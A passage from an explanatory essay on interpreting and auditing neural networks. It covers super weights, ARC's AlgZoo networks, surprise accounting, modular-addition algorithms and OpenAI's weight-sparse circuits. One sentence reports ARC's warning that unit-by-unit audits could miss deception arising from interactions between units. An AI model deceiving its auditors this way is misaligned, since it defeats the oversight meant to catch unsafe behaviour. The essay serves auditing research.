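This happens in language models, where researchers call it self-repair. In a well-studied task, the small model GPT-2 has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention components copy the name, and when researchers ablate them, others take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backups by removing a main group of components first, then ranking the rest by how much their ablation effects grow. It also proves that measurements on single parts of the intact network can fail to distinguish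 a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

Even the word "backup" may be too strong. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that complete removal gives a single data point, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on only when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

The opposite pattern, a joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects, is also common. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablating features in groups of three in a model trained on biological cells. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1 per cent of 5,000 cases and larger in only 0.14 per cent. This doesn't establish the redundancy claimed in the title, because the two weights into h2 show the same pattern although both are needed and neither can replace the other.

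### Interference weights

Superposition can also make a weight large even though it has no purpose. When a model represents 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions, the vectors for some unrelated tokens overlap, and each overlap acts as a connection between those tokens.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such connections in a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, which imitates the block's output using features that are easier to interpret. Then they multiplied the model's matrices together to get "virtual weights", which directly connect tokens, positions, features and output scores. This expanded the model to about 331 million weights.

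They gave a virtual weight two scores. Its effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. For a weight w that feeds the score of an output token directly,

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of [ s² · p · (1 − p) ]

where s is the activity at the source and p is the probability the model gives to that token. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the token has an even chance and about 0.0001 when its probability is one in 10,000. So a big weight towards a token that other parts of the model have already ruled out has almost no effect. The weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove it. Negative helpfulness means that the model does better without the weight.

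In the clearest example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. When Turner and his co-authors ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell and "E" rose to second place.

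The size of a weight is sometimes a helpful guide. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to Chinese characters and punctuation. But we can't tell from size alone whether it is helpful or misleading in a given case.

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful. Among weights of intermediate effectiveness, some were helpful and others harmful. A typical weight helped on some tokens and hurt on others, so it took a lot of data to establish even whether it helped or hurt on average.

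The remaining weights were still far too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would take 2.43 per cent of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is more than the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that finding the interference is necessary but not sufficient, and that a better set of features might allow a much sparser description. The result is limited because virtual weights are products of many raw weights, so no edit to a single raw weight corresponds to removing one virtual weight. The raw weights are probably harder to read, since each contributes to very many of these products.

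### Single weights that a model cannot do without

Most individual weights in a language model make little difference, but a small minority are very influential, as Cui and Wang (2024) found across several model families in *Cherry on Top*. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, showed that removing just one of a few extreme weights can destroy a model's ability to write. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average cross-entropy, rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing.

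In Llama-7B the fatal weight, called the super weight, is one entry in the matrix through which an early MLP block writes to the residual stream. According to Apple, where the research took place, removing thousands of other outlier weights, some of them larger, does only slight damage. The super weight produces a huge activation that stays in the residual stream through all later layers, with the same size and position whatever the prompt. This activation lowers the probabilities of very common words such as "the". Without it, those probabilities rise sharply and words with more content become less likely.

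Later work has confirmed the effect and narrowed it. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the listed weights in five models, and all five collapsed. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951, as bad as choosing at random among about 48,000 tokens. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B cut its accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.3 to 25.6 per cent.

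In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and his co-authors take this as evidence that the phenomenon is not universal, but they picked those weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for spikes in the activations. The five models may still have super weights that a search by size misses. The test does confirm that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

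Their training experiments are more surprising, because they show that weights essential to what a network already does can be poor ones to adjust when teaching it something new. Training only the largest weights, whether 100 or as many as 8,192 of them, reduced accuracy on the science questions to about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.65 to 64.18 per cent, though the team ran this comparison only once.

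Ablation clearly shows that a super weight has a contribution of its own, but that contribution depends on the weights around it. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes a "super neuron", unit 7890, which writes to dimension 2533 of the residual stream. Apple lists the same coordinates for the super weight of Llama2-7B. The weights that feed this unit make it respond strongly only to the first token of a text, so the super weight passes on a signal that many other weights create. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces such giant activations to the normalization and MLP weights of one layer acting jointly.

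The super weight's special status also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the residual stream, as Ashkboos and colleagues did, should leave the model's text unchanged but spread this unit's output over thousands of dimensions, so that no single weight carries all of it. And because a super weight affects practically everything the model writes, it explains no particular answer. For example, finding a weight that a network needs in order to read at all does little to explain why it read a red sign as yellow.

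### More than one explanation for the same network

If single weights don't explain what a network does, a circuit might. An auditor would want there to be one correct circuit with one correct interpretation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is the case in networks small enough to check every possibility.

One of these computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. The team ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that got XOR right every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate that matched its activations, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

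They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that might implement them. They changed the activations in those places and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network were running the algorithm. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 different placements.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the benefit levelled off after four gates. Language models may benefit in the same way because they are trained on many tasks, but they are also much larger. Méloux and his co-authors acknowledge that their results may not carry over, but argue that somebody would need to show why the problem goes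 away.

It may not matter if several explanations are valid. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question.

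The pragmatic reply works when the rival explanations agree on every input. In an audit, they may agree only on the inputs that someone tested, as the two XOR networks did until the input was (2,0). Simplicity doesn't single out one explanation either, since Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left several candidates. They suggest a stricter test, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. Most of their 85 circuits would presumably fail, because each ignores units that are still running in the full network.

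### Directions and groups instead of weights

Many researchers would say that a single weight is the wrong unit of analysis. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that networks spread concepts over several units to work by Hinton in 1986. If a concept is a direction in activation space, the natural thing to explain is how the network reads one direction and writes another, which involves a whole pattern of weights.

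Much of the evidence suggests that contributions belong to groups of weights rather than to single weights. Rescaling can change the individual weights along a path without changing their product. The two weights into h2 together contribute −2 on (1,1), but there is no agreed way to divide that contribution between them. Backups show up only when researchers remove parts together. Even the super weight's effect depends on the unit that feeds it.

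But someone still has to choose the groups. Nine parameters can form 511 different groups, and the circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted were groups too. Directions raise the same difficulty. Turner and colleagues worked with features instead of raw weights and still had millions of connections left, partly because some of their features responded to several unrelated things. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to learn the groups from the network itself, by writing the weights as a sum of components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Other researchers train networks with most weights at zero, so that there are fewer weights to group.

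## Why a small network is not automatically an understandable one

A more direct way to have fewer weights to explain is to use a smaller network. With fewer parameters to inspect, an analyst might give each one a role and combine the roles into an account of what the network does. This works for the XOR network, whose nine numbers people picked by hand, but it may not work for a network trained by gradient descent, even one of the same size.

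The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published a good test of the argument in January 2026. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that ARC has spent much effort on has 432, and ARC has failed to understand it as fully.

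### A network with ten parameters

ARC has worked longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent, which means that they read the list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. A set of activations h, the hidden state, carries information from one step to the next. It starts at zero, and for a list x0, x1, …, x(n−1) the network computes

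h(t+1) = ReLU(A·h(t) + B·x(t))

logits = C·h(n)

The position with the largest logit is the network's answer. The network has no biases. With d hidden units and n numbers in the list, B has d weights, A has d² and C has n·d. That makes 10 parameters for two units and two numbers, 32 for four units and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen units and ten numbers.

In a list of two, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. After studying the trained ten-parameter network, ARC built a version by hand that always gives the right answer. Its B is (1, −1), the rows of A are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of C are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). On the list (3,1) it works like this:

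1. The first number gives B·3 = (3, −3), and the ReLU turns this into the hidden state (3,0).
2. A turns (3,0) into (−3,3). The second number adds B·1 = (1, −1), for a sum of (−2,2), and the ReLU leaves (0,2).
3. C turns (0,2) into the logits (−2,2). The second is larger, and the smaller number is indeed in second position.

For every list, the hidden units hold ReLU(x1 − x0) and ReLU(x0 − x1) after two steps, even if the first number is negative. One unit is therefore active when the second number is larger than the first, and the other when it is smaller. This account gives every weight a role, and together those roles explain the result.

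The trained network is similar but not identical, and it is wrong on about one list in 13,000. ARC first rescaled its hidden units, which changes nothing about its output, so that B became (1, −1). The rows of A then have the form (−p, q) and (r, −s), where p and s are at most 1 and q and r are at least 1. Suppose the first number is positive. If x1 is below p·x0, only the second unit is on at the end. If x1 is above r·x0, only the first is on. The answer is right in both cases. In between, both units are on and pull the logits in opposite directions:

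second logit − first logit = (u·p + v·r)·x0 − (u + v)·x1

Here u and v measure how strongly the two units affect the difference, and each combines two weights from C. For the answer to change exactly where x0 = x1, u·p + v·r must equal u + v. Training made the two sums equal to within about one part in 2,048. This mismatch and a similar one for negative first numbers produce two thin wedges of wrong answers, which cover about one part in 13,000 of the plane.

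It is hard to assign each weight its own role even in a trained network with ten parameters. The network is accurate because six of its weights balance one another, and none of them is right or wrong by itself.

### Counting the surprise

ARC calls this kind of deduction a mechanistic estimate, meaning a prediction of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights without running it on samples. Such estimates can be very crude. For a network that chooses among ten positions, one could guess 10 per cent without looking at the weights. ARC therefore compares an estimate with random sampling by checking which has the smaller squared error for the same amount of computation. For the ten-parameter network, the deduction takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to be as precise.

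A stricter standard is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability P has a surprise of log2(1/P) bits, so ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10 bits. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" on all 256 settings of its eight inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, or 256 bits. An analyst might notice that the last gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify. Since an OR gate outputs "true" on three quarters of random inputs, about 106 bits of surprise remain, for a total of 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this gate by gate brings the explanation to 23 bits and leaves no surprise,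 because "something or its opposite" is always true.

For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts about 40 bits.

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which number's coefficient is larger in each of the four regions where one hidden unit is on | 4 |
| That the two coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 in each of the two regions where both units are on | 22 |

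Agreement to one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits, and it occurs twice. The 4 bits in the middle row look redundant because those comparisons follow from the sizes of the weights in A, so the total is arguably 36. Because the calculation is nearly exact, almost nothing remains to be explained.

ARC says it fully understands a network when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. It thinks a surprise of 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because making the coefficients so nearly equal probably took optimization. The weights set an upper limit on that optimization, 320 bits if each is a 32-bit number. But nobody has measured how many bits training used, so even for a network this small, the claim of full understanding rests partly on judgment.

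### From 32 parameters to 432

The ten-parameter analysis was close to brute force, going through the network's six regions one by one. ARC did not think this approach was good enough for the 32-parameter network, which is 98.5 per cent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in that network to reduce the number of checks, and produced two estimates that need different amounts of computation and are roughly as efficient as sampling. It thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, though it is less sure, and it used what it learned to build a version that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

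The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Each of its 16 units can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 patterns. At 32 bits each, its weights take up only 13,824 bits. An explanation that covered the patterns one at a time could be far longer than the list of weights.

ARC looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden state instead. It found that units 2 and 4 are almost isolated from the others. At each step, unit 2 becomes the sum of the two units' previous values, and unit 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it does not. On a list that begins 2, 5, 3, they behave as follows.

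| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative), and unit 2 holds the largest of the numbers before the latest. Unit 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest. Units 6 and 1 hold a similar gap but leave one recent number out of the comparison. This is useful because the maximum falls only if the omitted number was the largest, in which case it falls to the second-largest.

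ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that leaves out each of the ten positions in turn and is 99 per cent accurate. People can explain this network, but it needs 22 hidden units, or 726 parameters by the formula above, which makes it larger than the one they can't explain.

The analysis does not extend to the other 11 units of the trained network, most of which have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in its own design. Its descriptions of the five decoded units are also approximate, and it has not worked out how the errors accumulate. So ARC can't deduce the 95.3 per cent figure from the weights. Running the network on 10,000 random lists would give that figure to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network by deduction a major research breakthrough. It has set this as a public challenge and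 requires methods to work on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, because a single close estimate could be luck.

At least two readers attempted the challenge in the comments. One described units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula that uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variance in those units' activations, but it did not explain most of the other units or how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

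Keane found that the network becomes 100 per cent accurate when all but the two largest inputs are set to zero, which suggests that the smaller inputs cause its errors. Almost every ablation hurt accuracy badly, so there were no idle units to discard. Keane then recorded which units are on at each step. Once that pattern is known, the ReLUs become linear and the steps combine into a single matrix, which ordinary linear algebra can analyse. This is progress, but both readers got much of their description by running the network and watching it. ARC replied to one of them that a mechanistic estimate would require deducing such patterns from the weights.

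ARC's blog listed no solution as of late September 2026. In June, an ARC researcher wrote that the organization did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, in which one must find the structure that training has added and use it to improve an estimate. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives the organization about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

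### Large random networks can be easier to predict

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of feedforward networks with random weights when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. Their method does not run the network on any input.

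The calculation follows the whole distribution of activations through the layers. Take a unit with weights 3 and 4 whose inputs are two independent standard normal numbers. Its weighted sum z is also normal, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU(z) is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. In the next layer the inputs are no longer normal, so the calculation becomes approximate. But a sum of many weakly related numbers is nearly normal, so the approximation improves as layers get wider. To correct the remaining error, Wu and colleagues track the distribution's cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from normal.

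ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, a version of its method reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. On actual hardware the method is often slower than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize it.

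The advantage grows for rare events. Sampling 5,695 inputs gives almost no information about the probability of an event that happens once in half a million. With a similar amount of computation, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of that size with a relative error below 30 per cent. An auditor worried about rare failures would find this more useful than a more accurate estimate of the average.

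A network of this kind with four hidden layers has 327,680 weights. ARC can beat sampling at predicting the average output of a random network that size, but it can't deduce the accuracy of the trained network, which is less than 1/700 the size. Small size can even be a disadvantage, because the normal approximation is less accurate when layers are narrow. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any such method can match sampling on narrow networks at high precision.

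The trained network is hard to analyze because training adds structure to it. ARC explains that particular high-order deviations can become important in a trained network, and that its method would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. It has not yet shown how to produce that advice. ARC and the company AIcrowd have also opened a contest to improve the method for random networks. The first prize round uses 32 hidden layers, up from 8, because existing methods do badly on deep networks. AIcrowd describes the same problem for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

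A successful mechanistic estimate might still not give an auditor the reasons they want. The goal in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) is full understanding by an algorithm, whereas most interpretability research aims for partial understanding by people. An algorithm could deduce that a network fails once in a million cases without giving an explanation that a person could follow.

### Two ways to add on a clock

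Even when people understand one small network, their explanation may not fit the next. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as when three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small one-layer transformers to add two numbers this way on a clock with 59 positions.

Earlier research had found that such a network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. This "Clock" algorithm has to multiply, because the cosine of a sum of angles is made of products:

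cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

The attention block can do the multiplication. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it could not multiply, the network still learned to add, but by a different method, which they called "Pizza". This method averages the two points on the circle. The average lies on the line through the centre that points halfway between the two angles, at a distance of |cos((α − β)/2)| from the centre. The network can work out the sum from that line and distance without multiplying.

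Unlike the Clock, the Pizza method is less reliable when the two points are almost opposite each other, because their average is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. For numbers 29 positions apart, the average is only about 0.03 from the centre. If another copy of the algorithm places the numbers twice as far apart around the circle, the average for the same pair is almost 1 from the centre. This helps explain why some of the networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel and combined their results.

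Zhong and colleagues found that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks used neither. An auditor who checked one of these networks and approved another because it had the same task, data and accuracy could therefore be wrong about how the second one works. McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these solutions are not really distinct but are versions of one abstract procedure, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. Both views may be right at different levels of detail, but a description abstract enough to cover every version will give less information about what a particular weight does.

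It would help to know when an explanation of one network also applies to another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes an algorithm that estimates whether two networks share an interpretation by comparing their internal representations.

The problem seems to be worse in smaller networks. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, such as holding a value in memory and comparing it with a later one. They measured how much networks trained on the same task differed in their weights, in how their activations changed over time and in their behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training. Wider networks were more alike on all three measures, as were networks trained with a penalty that pushed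 weights towards zero.

This is compatible with the finding by Méloux and colleagues that the number of possible circuit readings rose steeply with width, because they counted rival explanations of a single network, while Huang and Rajan compared separately trained networks. A wider network may well be more typical of its kind and also open to more interpretations. Huang and Rajan also found that harder tasks made the networks' activations more alike but their weights more different, another reason for caution about explanations based on single weights.

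### Pruning, distillation and lower precision

The AlgZoo networks were small from the start. Engineers more often shrink a network that already works, for example by pruning, distilling or quantizing it. Distillation trains a small "student" network to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher". Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one with fewer digits. Engineers don't usually use these methods to make a network easier to understand.

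Removing a weight from a network can make its description longer, as ARC's hand-built network shows. If we delete the top left weight of A, which is −1, the first hidden unit ends up holding ReLU(x1) instead of ReLU(x1 − x0) whenever the first number is positive. The network is still right on (3,1), with logits of (−1,1). On (3,2), the hidden state is (2,1) and the logits are (1,−1), so the answer is wrong. The network now fails whenever both numbers are positive and the second is between half the first and the whole of it, which is about 5 per cent of random lists. An accurate description of the pruned network has to include this exception.

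This is an extreme case, because the hand-built network has no weights to spare, while large networks usually have many. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) reports an experiment that pruned an image classifier and counted the units that respond to a concept people recognize. The count stayed about the same until more than 90 per cent of the weights had been removed. So removing most of the weights did not make more units readable by this measure.

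The effect also depends on whether the reduction removes connections or units. Removing connections leaves fewer paths to follow, but a network with fewer units can be harder to read, because it may have to rely more on superposition if it still has to represent as many features.

In distillation, a student network that matches its teacher's outputs need not compute them in the same way, just as two XOR networks can agree on four inputs and disagree on a fifth. An auditor therefore needs an explanation of whichever network the company deploys. If the company deploys the teacher but shows the auditor the student because it is easier to read, the explanation may not apply to the teacher.

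Quantization leaves the number of weights unchanged, so there is just as much to inspect. It can also disrupt relationships between weights that a network depends on. In the formula for the trained ten-parameter network, suppose that u and v are both 1, p is 0.8 and r is 1.2. The two sides balance, since 0.8 + 1.2 = 1 + 1. Rounding the weights to multiples of 0.25 changes p to 0.75 and r to 1.25, and the two sides happen to still balance. But if only r changes, the boundary tilts, and the network gets about one list in 500 wrong. Round numbers, like those in ARC's hand-built network, are easier to read, but ARC got them by understanding the network and redesigning it.

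### Clear parts and hard questions

The last step in the argument for small networks is that knowing what each part does is enough to explain the whole network. This can be false even if every part has a perfectly clear role.

Consider a list of conditions on some switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". Finding out whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the conditions is a famous problem called 3-SAT. It is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would give a fast method for thousands of other hard problems, and nobody knows one. A network with a single hidden layer can encode any such list. If a, b and c are 1 for on and 0 for off, the hidden unit

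h = ReLU(b − a − c)

is 1 when the condition above is broken and 0 otherwise. One such unit for each condition, and an output of 1 minus their sum, give a network that outputs 1 only when every condition holds.

With 100 switches and 420 conditions, this network has fewer than 2,500 nonzero parameters. Anyone can say what each hidden unit does, and each weight traces to a written condition, so the network has complete requirements traceability. But that doesn't tell an auditor whether the network ever outputs 1. To find out, the auditor has to solve a 3-SAT problem with 2^100 possible settings. Good solvers would handle most problems of this size, but the worst cases and larger problems are difficult.

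Other kinds of explanation have similar limits. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) considered the smallest set of input values that fixes a model's output whatever the other inputs are. A computer can find this set quickly for a single threshold unit. The problem is NP-complete for a decision tree, which people generally consider easy to interpret, and for a network with hidden layers it is in a class that researchers believe to be harder still. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search for a circuit are intractable and that some are hard even to approximate, though more modest versions are feasible. These are worst-case results, so they don't establish how hard the problems are for the networks that people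 actually train.

ARC also warns that an auditor who checks a network's units one at a time would miss deception that arises from how the units interact. The auditor might reason that no single unit can be deceptive and so conclude that the network is safe.

### What small size does buy

A small network does make some exhaustive tests possible. A computer can test all 1,024 combinations of present and absent weights in the ten-parameter network. The 432-parameter network has about 10^130 such combinations, too many to test, but a computer can still test all 93,096 pairs of weights and all 65,536 combinations of hidden units. Ablating every combination of hidden units would reveal any backups, but a language model has too many units for this to be feasible.

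Checking a proposed explanation also takes little compute. Running the 432-parameter network on one list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can compare an explanation with the network on a million lists in seconds. If the explanation is wrong in one case out of a thousand, the test will almost certainly reveal the error. That is probably why readers could make so much progress in their spare time.

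Small size also makes proofs possible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others, proves lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. The most precise proof tries every possible input and is very long. The shortest proves only that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent, which is true of any network and therefore not useful. Between these extremes, the researchers used their knowledge of the network's structure to get shorter proofs for a given bound, or better bounds for a given proof length.

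The shorter proofs gave looser limits, though. A proof has to account for every way the parts might interfere with one another, including ways that hardly ever matter, and it must assume the worst case wherever it doesn't check. ARC estimated the same transformer's accuracy by approximating the interference instead of bounding it. This estimate came much closer to the true accuracy, but the result isn't guaranteed. ARC expects this problem to make proofs unworkable for large networks. The problem is manageable for a small network, because an auditor who finds the short proofs too loose can still check every input.

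## Networks trained to use very few connections

A network with few units may have to store several features in each, but a network with few connections can still have plenty of units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models of this second kind, trained at OpenAI. Most of their weights are exactly zero, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A unit that can read and write only a few numbers cannot easily spread one concept over many places. A weight of zero also cannot carry the interference that makes many weights in an ordinary model misleading.

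### How training removes connections

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, mostly with 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. The training data is Python code written by earlier OpenAI models. Training is conventional except that, after every step, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two. If a training step leaves them at 0.90, −0.31, 0.30 and 0.05, the two smallest in magnitude, 0.30 and 0.05, are set to zero. The next step still computes a slope for all four, so the third weight can return, but only if that one step makes it larger in magnitude than one of the weights that were kept. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method doesn't explore the possible patterns of connections as efficiently as it could. Their network starts dense,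 and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training.

A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance in a finished network, but selecting weights by size probably does less harm during training, because the remaining weights can adjust. An alternative that penalizes nonzero weights more smoothly gave slightly worse results at every level of sparsity.

The model keeps one dense part, a table of about 4.2 million entries, one for every pair of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount by which the latest token raises or lowers the score of one possible next token. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow each other.

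### Finding the circuit for a task

A sparse model can still have millions of connections, so Gao and colleagues look for the few that matter for a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. Each part they can remove, which they call a node, is a single MLP unit, a single channel inside an attention block, or a point where a block reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes.

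A second round of training decides which nodes to keep. It gives each node a number, keeps the node if the number is positive, and adjusts the numbers to minimize

task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

where k sets the price of a node. Keeping or dropping a node is a yes-or-no choice and has no slope, so backpropagation uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The deleted nodes stay fixed at their average activation over the training data. The circuit for a task is the smallest one found with a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. Before measuring that loss, the program also rescales and shifts the circuit's logits, and Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

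### Nine connections that close a quotation

Text in Python can start with a single or a double quotation mark, but it must end with the same kind. The circuit for matching the closing mark to the opening one has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The circuit uses one attention head, one of several parts of an attention block that work in parallel. In a head, every position in the text has a key and a value, and the current position has a query. The product of the query and an earlier position's key determines how much weight that position gets. The head then takes the weighted average of the values. Gao and colleagues number every part of the circuit in their diagram.

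| Edge | From | To | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channel 205 | MLP unit 2790 | Detects an opening single quote |
| 2 | Channel 207 | MLP unit 863 | Detects an opening double quote |
| 3 | Unit 2790 | Channel 985 | Signals "a quote is here" |
| 4 | Unit 863 | Channel 985 | Signals the same for a double quote |
| 5 | Unit 2790 | Channel 460 | Makes the channel negative for a single quote |
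| 6 | Unit 863 | Channel 460 | Makes the channel positive for a double quote |
| 7 | Channel 985 | Key in head 82 | Marks the position of the quote |
| 8 | Channel 460 | Value in head 82 | Supplies the type of quote |
| 9 | Value in head 82 | Channel 83 | Delivers the type to the last position |

The first six edges are in the first layer and the other three are in a later one. If the product of query and key is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at the 19 other tokens, the softmax gives the opening quote e^8/(e^8 + 19), or 99.4 per cent, of the attention, so the head copies the quote's type almost unchanged. The sign of channel 83 determines which closing quote the model predicts.

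The nine edges are enough for the task when everything else is held at its average, and deleting them from the full model makes it fail. This comes close to causal traceability for one behaviour, but it involves some simplification. The circuit treats the query as a constant. When Gao and colleagues held the query constant on all kinds of code, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed it altogether, so the query's variation has a small effect outside this task.

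The two MLP units and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, 32 of which this circuit doesn't use. Only some nodes have the same meaning on all the training data. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for only three of the 20 tasks, which they chose because the tasks looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of the models remain unexplained.

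### An explanation that predicted mistakes

The circuit for closing lists is messier but makes a better test. In Python, a list inside another list may need two closing brackets, while a flat list needs one. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages them over all the text so far. A second head, in a later layer, makes the model output two closing brackets if that average is above a threshold.

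The explanation implies that the model will make mistakes, because it relies on an average rather than a count. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a flat list of 10 tokens. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists on the full, unpruned model, and it did stop predicting the second closing bracket. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment above the list. The long nested lists even caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

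This is stronger evidence for an auditor than a low task loss, because the explanation predicted failures of the whole model on inputs not used to find the circuit. But the explanation is incomplete. Gao and colleagues removed some nodes by hand and rescaled others to compensate, which can hide superposition. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217.

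### Sparse and dense models compared

Gao and colleagues pruned a dense model whose loss on ordinary code was about the same as a sparse model's. At each task loss they required, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

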